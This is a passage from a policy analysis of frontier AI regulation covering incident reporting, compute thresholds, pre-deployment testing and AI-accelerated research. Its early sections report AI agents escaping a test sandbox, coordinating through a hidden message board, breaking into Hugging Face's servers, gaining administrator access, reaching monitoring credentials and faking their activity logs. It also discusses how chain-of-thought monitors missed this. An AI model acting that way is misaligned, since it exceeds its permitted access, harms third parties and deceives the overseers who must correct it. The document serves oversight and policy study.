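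| 8 July | Regained internet access and rebuilt the message board | – |
| 10–12 July | Found exposed passwords and broke into Hugging Face's servers | Did not know |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert, began stopping the tests and investigated |
| 20–21 July | – | Linked the activity to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the June alert to agents using the message board to move through the network, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face found the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

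All four conditions held. The break-in had intermediate steps, people saw several of them, the agents repeated them, and about six weeks passed between the sightings in May and the first commands on Hugging Face's servers. The warning still failed because the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI concedes that some signals should have triggered an earlier response.

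OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors that might have helped. These programs check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and the company was using them on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because the investigators improved their monitoring for this type of behaviour after they knew what to look for.

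The incident also shows why multiplying the chances of separate failures can underestimate the risk, since an agent that gets past one safeguard may find credentials that help it get past the next. According to Axios, the agents could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's internal systems, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring.

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis of the agents' behaviour, but Mission Local reported that they had agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how it investigated the problem. They could also study only a short period, which ended on 13 July. It began on 26 June according to Mission Local and on 7 July according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*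 (2026), so either way it excluded the sightings in May.

### Why California's law did not require a report

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody had been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident did not apply.

The part about models that deceive their developers is less clear. KQED's article says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. Mission Local also reported that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. The state could perhaps have argued that this was deception that materially increased catastrophic risk, but it did not.

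The gap was partly a political choice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes legislators made to address opposition to the bill. One limited certain types of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, and another removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

A broader definition would not have been enough without a short deadline. Suppose the law had covered the agents' behaviour from the start. The date of the report would have depended on when the 15-day clock began:

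| OpenAI discovers the incident | Report due in California (15 days) | Report due with a 72-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Mid-June | Early June |
| 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July | 20 July | 8 July |
| 19 July | 3 August | 22 July |

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Under California's deadline, only a report about the events in May would have arrived before then, and state officials would have had to recognise a danger that OpenAI's own staff had missed. Under the 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois have chosen, a report about the June alert or the July outage could also have arrived in time. The difference between the two deadlines mattered much less for wrongful refusals that accumulated slowly.

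### What OpenAI and Wiener asked for

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. These would include conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

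The word "could" is an improvement because it lets an incident count before anybody suffers harm. The reference to other organisations is a weakness. A company could argue that the message board and the administrator access in June did not yet threaten anyone else, because both were inside OpenAI's systems.

Monitoring also costs money. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI said its new safeguards need substantial engineering work and computing power. One expert in the article suggested that rules requiring such safeguards could help OpenAI by burdening smaller competitors. That possibility is a reason to be wary of OpenAI's wording, but a small company whose agents can break into other people's servers needs monitoring too.

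Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED soon after the disclosure that he still considered the law strong but did not think the work was finished. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. An auditor might have noticed that the monitors were not running on hacking tests, but an annual audit could easily have come too late.

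In September, Senator Scott Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws called for the leading companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. Third parties would verify the agreement, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office. Slower development would give people more time to act on a precursor, but they would still need a way to find out about it.

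### Threat-intelligence reports

Developers also publish *threat-intelligence reports* on people who misuse their models, describing who the users were, what they tried to do and how the developer stopped them. They can provide warning before an attacker succeeds, because the developer sees requests as well as results.

In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of the August hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic described an espionage campaign that her team had investigated in September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic shut the operation down, notified the victims and published its findings that November. Defenders therefore had evidence, about eight months before the break-in at Hugging Face, that an AI system could carry out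 most of an intrusion.

OpenAI's report of October 2026 dealt with a different type of misuse. The company had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Some of the Russian claims spread far enough to draw official denials, while the Iranian group's AI-written comments seemed to attract little attention. Such findings help officials judge which groups are attempting these campaigns and how well they succeed. They are of little use for judging the risk of a pathogen, because propaganda does harm roughly in proportion to the number of people it reaches.

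The five cases of suspicious biological work that Anthropic reported in September are closer to a precursor of that kind. But five is the number of cases the company found and chose to publish, so it can't be used as f in the nuclear calculation. If next year's report describes ten, attempts may have doubled, or Anthropic may have become better at finding them. Successive reports would be easier to compare if developers also described how they searched and how much traffic they covered.

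### Where the warning fails

Developers can't report incidents they have no way to observe. At the same hearing, a researcher from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explained that developers can't see how people use open-weight models on their own computers. Guru added that attackers now split their work, giving simple steps to open-weight models and returning to a frontier model to finish. Each request that reaches the frontier developer may look fairly harmless.

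Other precursors are in a company's own records, but nobody has read them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 logs from its own tests and by August had found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic said that, unlike in OpenAI's case, the model had not broken out of a sandbox, because an outside contractor had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. At least one of the models involved was not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about such models. Anthropic might not have looked without OpenAI's disclosure, and KQED pointed out that silence from other developers did not mean they had no such incidents.

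Warning also becomes less likely as attackers become more competent. Suppose each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability q, and the authorities notice one failed attempt in ten. The chance that the first success comes without any warning is q / (1 − 0.9(1 − q)). If q is 1 per cent, attackers usually fail many times first, and the chance of no warning is 9 per cent. If a better model raises q to 50 per cent, that chance rises to 91 per cent, even though the authorities still notice one failure in ten. Failed biological attacks may also be harder to notice than this assumes, because an amateur whose culture doesn't grow can throw it away without anyone else knowing.

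There may be no failed attempts to report, because people seldom try a task with a model that is plainly useless for it. The capability can therefore appear before anyone has tried to misuse it. Guru told the hearing that two years earlier Anthropic's models had scored close to zero on its cybersecurity tests. In April 2026 its Mythos Preview model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic learned this from evaluations before it gave outsiders access, and a record of attacks with earlier models would have been a poor substitute for those evaluations.

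### Reporting behaviour and test results

These failures are a strong argument against waiting for harm, but an incident report can come before any harm occurs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition of an incident that includes near misses. A law could go further and require a report when a model first gets past a control its developer relies on, or when it passes a test of a dangerous skill.

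A trigger based on test results would cover a capability that nobody has tried to misuse. It could also give some warning about an open-weight model, if the developer tests the model and reports the result before releasing the weights. After the release, a report can only help defenders work out what to prepare for.

One drawback of a broad reporting rule is the number of reports it would produce. Suppose that in 1 per cent of 141,000 test runs an agent tries something outside its instructions. A rule that covered every such attempt would produce 1,410 reports, and the three serious cases would be easy to overlook. Sidhu and colleagues warn that as systems grow, it may become harder to balance sensitivity against the burden of frequent alerts. A rule limited to agents that defeat a control would produce far fewer reports but miss attempts that almost worked. Developers could report those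 as periodic totals.

Secrecy is harder to settle, because a useful report may describe an unfixed software flaw or explain how a model helped with a weapon, and those details must stay confidential for a time. But OpenAI's public disclosure led Anthropic to search its logs, and a confidential report held in a state office would not have. Anonymised alerts like the ones NASA sends to pilots would work reasonably well, because other developers need to know that agents can communicate through a package service, but not whose agents did it.

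A duty to report what a company discovers can give the company a reason not to look. A developer that runs no monitors on its internal tests will have very little to report. OpenAI's disclosure also led to a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general and an investigation in California. Both may well be justified, since another company was the victim, but they show competitors that disclosure can bring legal trouble. Lawmakers could reduce the penalty for a precursor that a developer reports promptly, and keep the full penalty for harm to others and for concealment.

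### Which reforms would help most

The most obviously valuable change is to stop requiring injury for an incident to be reportable. Developers should have to report any case where a model gained access they had forbidden, disabled monitoring or copied itself elsewhere, including during training and internal tests. OpenAI would then have had to report the internet access in May, provided the team that saw it had passed the information on.

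A duty to report incidents must come with a duty to monitor for them, or the companies that monitor least will report the fewest incidents. Monitoring should cover every test in which agents can run code, and outsiders should be able to inspect the logs. Independent auditors could check a sample of those logs for unreported incidents and confirm that the monitors were running. In September, OpenAI supported California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

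Incident reports should state which barriers failed, which held and which model was involved. Officials could then estimate c for each new model instead of relying on old figures. Adding these details would take little extra work once a developer had investigated the incident, and it would be more useful than counting incidents faster.

Even a 72-hour report is slow compared with the agents. California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) cites Hugging Face's finding that the agents carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Someone inside the company must therefore be able to stop a test before any authority hears about it. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The staff who received the alert on 27 June had no such rule,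 and the test continued.

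## Compute thresholds: using training size as a trigger

Legislators who require companies to monitor agents or report break-ins by those agents have to specify in advance which companies the duty covers. Several legislatures have based this on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This number is the model's *training compute*, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a *compute threshold* is the amount above which legal duties begin.

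### How to count the operations

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict each token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which makes six operations per parameter per token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N counts only the "active" parameters.

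A model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations.

The developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it knows the total in advance. An inspector can check the figure against hardware records by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second perform about 10^25 operations in 30 days. At $2 per chip per hour, the run costs about $14 million, and one ten times as large costs about $140 million. Few companies can pay that, so a threshold picks out a short list of developers without anyone having to examine a model.

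Training compute was also once a good indicator of a model's ability. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining compute. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that frontier AI laws were still largely based on the assumption that more pretraining was the way to more capable models, just as companies were turning to other methods.

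### What happens above the line

| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission; test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
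| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Similar to California's, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports |

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold carries systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold. California's technology department can only recommend changes, starting in 2027, and the Legislature would have to pass them.

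### The same ability takes less training every year

Researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from each training operation, such as better model designs and cleaner data. If these gains cut the number of operations needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, an ability that first took C operations takes C / g^t after t years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that g is about six, so a capability that took 10^26 operations to train would take 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. At that rate, a dangerous ability that first appears at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take fewer than the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months.

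*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper, found slower progress, with the training needed for a given performance halving about every eight months (plausible range five to 14 months). An eight-month halving time makes g about 2.8, and the same ability would still need 1.25 × 10^25 operations after two years, just above the EU's line.

The two estimates measure different things. The earlier one used models' accuracy at predicting text up to 2023, while the later one used scores on a wide range of benchmarks, which also reflect what a model learns after pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over its predecessor grew with model size. A big laboratory could therefore save more computation than a small one from the same invention. Some gains were one-off corrections,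 such as the discovery in 2022 that developers had been balancing model size and training data poorly. The starting point can also inflate the estimated rate. If the developer of the first model to reach some score used a lot of computation to make up for poor methods, almost any later model will look efficient.

I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

Even at the slower rate, the compute needed to train a model to a given ability falls to an eighth in two years, so a fixed threshold gradually stops catching the models it was meant to cover.

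### Most Claude models fell below California's line

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited algorithmic progress and said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. An authority that relied on outside estimates would also have overestimated the compute, so it needs the developer's own records.

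The figure includes later training as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

That possibility matters because a single model above the threshold brings a company under SB 53, so the law covers Anthropic if Mythos crossed it. But most of the duties apply only to the company's *frontier models*, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. As the statute is worded, Anthropic would not have to publish a report on a Claude model that took 5 × 10^25 operations, or tell the state about a critical safety incident involving it. Anthropic has long published safety reports voluntarily, but a less open company could decide not to.

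The law adds up successive stages of training. If a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 3 × 10^25 to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. New York's law has the same 10^26 threshold, so it probably leaves a similar gap. The EU's lower threshold would cover a Claude model that took 5 × 10^25 operations.

### Ability that training size doesn't show

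After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks such as writing code and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The laws count these operations, but a relatively small number of them can add a lot of ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI's pretraining results barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index nonetheless began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

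*Distillation* trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, so the smaller model gains abilities that somebody else's computation produced. Goemans and colleagues brought a later version of Qwen3-4B up to the level of o3-mini. Qwen3-4B has about 4 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in 2025 by passing a version of the RAISE Act that also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Amendments later aligned the act with California's law.

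Extra computation during use, such as longer reasoning, can also replace some training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that normally takes 10^26 training operations but might take only 10^24 if the model does more computation during use. None of the thresholds he reviewed includes that extra computation.

This route may become more important. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark data to estimate that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more computation at the time of use. He expects increases of that size to become impractical soon, which would leave longer reasoning as the main source of further gains from this type of training.

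Longer reasoning raises the cost of every answer, which limits harms that grow with use more than dangers that arrive with capability. If a hundredfold increase in computation raised the cost of an answer from 10 cents to $10, a welfare office with a million claims would pay $10 million instead of $100,000 and might well decide against it, while an attacker who needs 50 good answers would pay only $500.

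### Limits on pretraining loss

One alternative is to measure what pretraining achieved instead of how much computation it used. *Pretraining loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in text it hadn't seen. *Perplexity* is the same measure on a different scale, e^loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

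In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use this as a shared measure. He wants them to agree on limits that none of them will cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he predicts "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He doesn't know what these capabilities will be, and developers may not be testing for them.

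Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when a more efficient method produces a better pretrained model, even if the number of operations stays the same. But Kaplan raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

The first is that it misses reinforcement learning. Anthropic's internal index of general capability gives OpenAI's GPT-4o 127 points and its reasoning model o1 142.5, although their losses are almost the same, as the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The article cautions that the index scores came from tests with different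 settings.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could raise a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens zero probability, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch this trick, though subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in method.

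The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes a related concern of Anthropic's, that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused methods an overhang. Progress could jump if the limit ended or someone broke it.

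Comparing companies is also difficult because loss per token depends on how each model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one splits the page into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8, and the second looks much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this if both companies used the same test text, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily supply that text.

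Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss as one part of a broader agreement. Their argument is reasonable, since an incomplete limit can slow development and be improved later. Kaplan's objections are weaker against a trigger than against a limit, because a developer has much less reason to manipulate a number that would only require it to run some tests than one that would halt its next model.

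### Rules for whole companies, and direct measures of ability

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should instead cover whole companies, selected by something like their annual spending on AI research and development. A covered company's duties could extend to all its activities, including its research and its internal use of models. This approach would reach the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because Anthropic would be covered regardless of how much compute each model took to train.

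Spending is a better test than revenue for this purpose. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has no product has almost no revenue, so the parts of SB 53 that apply only above $500 million in revenue would not cover it, however capable its models were. Neither test covers a small company that distils a dangerous model cheaply and publishes the weights.

The most obvious replacement is to measure ability directly. Kaplan wants developers to track what models can do after training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing AI's share of the company's research, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates its computing power. These measures are more closely tied to the danger, but they take more work than counting operations,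 and somebody has to choose what to test.

| Trigger | Available before training? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Efficient methods, distillation, computation at the time of use |
| Pretraining loss | Only as a forecast | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Revenue or research spending | Yes | Small developers with capable models |
| Measured ability | No | Skills that nobody tests; tools that users add later |

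### A first filter

A compute threshold is most useful for deciding whose models deserve closer scrutiny. How low to set it depends on how burdensome that scrutiny is. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported his argument that this was about 100 times below the training compute of the leading models and could burden smaller developers.

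Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 models a year cross a threshold of 10^25 operations and five of them have a dangerous ability. If every model needs a $10 million safety review, the total is $500 million, and Sacks has a good point. If every model first takes a $100,000 test, and only the five that fail get the full review, the total is $55 million. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would save some of that money but could miss a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. A low threshold with a cheap initial test therefore seems better than a high threshold with expensive duties, as long as the test is reasonably accurate.

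Sacks and his opponents may also want the threshold to serve different purposes. A threshold meant to follow the most advanced models should rise as they grow, while one meant to catch a particular dangerous ability has to fall, by a factor of six every year if Ho and colleagues are right, unless defences have improved. After two years, reaching the ability that once took a $140 million training run would cost about $4 million at the same prices, and too many companies could afford that for the threshold to produce a short list. Training size can help an authority find the first developers to reach an ability, but it is a poor way to find those who follow. Bommasani and colleagues sensibly recommend that lawmakers be ready to replace the measure as well as update the number.

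None of these adjustments would help with the benefits office. A simple statistical model with 50 variables, fitted to ten million past claims, takes a few billion operations for each pass through the data, which a phone can do in seconds. If a national system used it to decide claims, it would wrongly refuse as many people as a frontier model with the same error rate. A size trigger for this kind of harm would have to count decisions or users. The AI Act does a little of this for general-purpose models by letting the Commission consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

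## Pre-deployment testing and capability thresholds

A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold still has to find out whether the model is dangerous. *Pre-deployment testing* assesses a model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards around them before release. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The best-known thresholds come from companies' own policies, such as the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework.

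### From a threat to a decision

For the pathogen, a developer would go through five steps:

1. Name the threat, including the attacker. "Biology" is too vague to test, but an amateur with a science degree trying to make a known virus is specific enough.
2. Set the threshold, for example that the model doubles this person's chance of success.
3. Measure what the model can do when testers draw out its abilities fully. They train away its refusals, give it tools and let it try many times.
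4. Compare the result with the threshold, leaving a margin for error.
5. Add safeguards or delay the release if the model is over the threshold or too close to it.

Testers can easily underestimate a model in the third step if they run it too few times. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview 1,000 times to look for bugs in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found several, including one that lets an attacker remotely crash any computer running the system. Suppose a single run had a 0.3 per cent chance of finding that bug (an invented figure). Ten runs would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it, and 1,000 runs would have a 95 per cent chance. A determined attacker may be able to pay for 1,000 runs too, so a ten-run test that found nothing would have been falsely reassuring.

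The margin in the fourth step has to cover any capability that people add to the model after release. If the threshold is 50 per cent success on some set of tasks, and better tools typically add 15 points within a year of release, the developer should act when the model reaches 35 per cent.

Pre-deployment test results are often unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for weapons advice, though it hadn't confirmed this. Adding safeguards despite such doubt is sensible when the possible harm is much greater than the burden of the safeguards.

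### Benchmarks, red teams and trials

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually with automatic scoring. In an expert *red-team exercise*, specialists such as virologists or hackers spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from the model. A controlled trial randomly assigns novices to work with or without the model and measures the model's *uplift*, which is the difference in how many succeed.

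| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Quick, cheap and easy to repeat on every new model | A high score may not carry over to real work |
| Expert red-team exercise | Can find problems that nobody wrote a question about | Depends on the experts, and has no comparison group |
| Controlled trial | Measures what the model adds for real people | Slow, expensive and often too small |

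AI systems can perform much better on benchmarks than on real work. When METR (2025), a non-profit that tests frontier models, gave an AI agent a few real software tasks, the agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review.

The 2025 laboratory trial whose transcripts Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined is an example of the third method. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with only the internet. Between June and August, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group. The researchers estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical single task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

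That result is only moderately reassuring about the models of mid-2025, because the range includes more than a doubling. It is much less reassuring about later models, because a 2026 model corrected some of the advice that had held the novices back. A developer can't run a three-month trial on every model it trains, but it can benchmark them all and save the trials for those that come close to a threshold.

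### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing. They know best how to draw out a model's abilities, but they have a commercial reason to prefer low scores for dangerous capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release by agreement with the developers. Their staff can use classified knowledge about weapons that companies lack, but both bodies depend on developers for access and time, and neither can block a release. Some observers have criticized the results, including Transformer in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026).

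METR is the best-known outside evaluator. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations fund METR and that it accepts no payment for its assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models. METR (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025 and announced that it would start assessing the risk from whole companies instead of focusing on single models.

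The value of an outside test depends on what the testers can see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, the best of current practice, for frontier AI generally, and the second for the leading companies in the near term.

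On 29 September 2026, the White House added a voluntary framework, the Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Basu (2026) summarized the terms more critically, as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

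External audits could improve testing considerably if the auditors get real access. But a company that ignored its auditor's findings would be breaking a voluntary commitment, not a law, and developers that never signed the commitment aren't bound by it.

### When AI speeds up AI research

An AI system that does AI research can be dangerous even if only its developer uses it. Faster research could bring medical treatments sooner, but it could also bring forward the ability to make weapons, leave less time to prepare defences, and reduce people's role in building each new model.

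*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's policy. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company as a whole meets it if it observes or expects as much progress across its models in one year as it would otherwise make in two. For this second route, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

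Doubling progress is much harder than doubling what researchers get done, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. One simple model makes the rate of software progress proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With the same computing power, doubling the rate would take about 3.5 times as much labour, since 3.5^0.55 ≈ 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also accounts for factors such as ideas becoming harder to find, and estimates about ten times, though this figure is very uncertain.

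METR tried to measure, from inside Anthropic, how much faster the company is improving its models. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators there. They interviewed employees about fifteen times and examined the company's figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main public evidence for the acceleration is an index that combines many benchmark scores.

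| METR's comparison with March 2024 to October 2025 | Pace since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Index for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

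METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

METR also guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the share is below half. He argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that this extra power accounts for part of the acceleration. In the simple model above, doubling both labour and computing power doubles the rate of progress, so labour doesn't need to grow 3.5 times. This is a good objection to the 80 per cent figure, but it matters less for the threshold, because even 40 per cent could be a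 substantial part of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Anthropic removed much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic was concerned that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research would increase the risk METR was trying to measure. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Governments could reduce the problem by having officials with security clearance read the full report.

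### A threshold met on expectations

Anthropic had already been close to its threshold in the summer. In its August risk report, which covered events up to 15 July, the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company wrote that exceeding a factor of two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures.

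In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded from METR's later assessment that Anthropic had now crossed the threshold.

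The company's position changed quickly in the autumn, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public:

| 2026 | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
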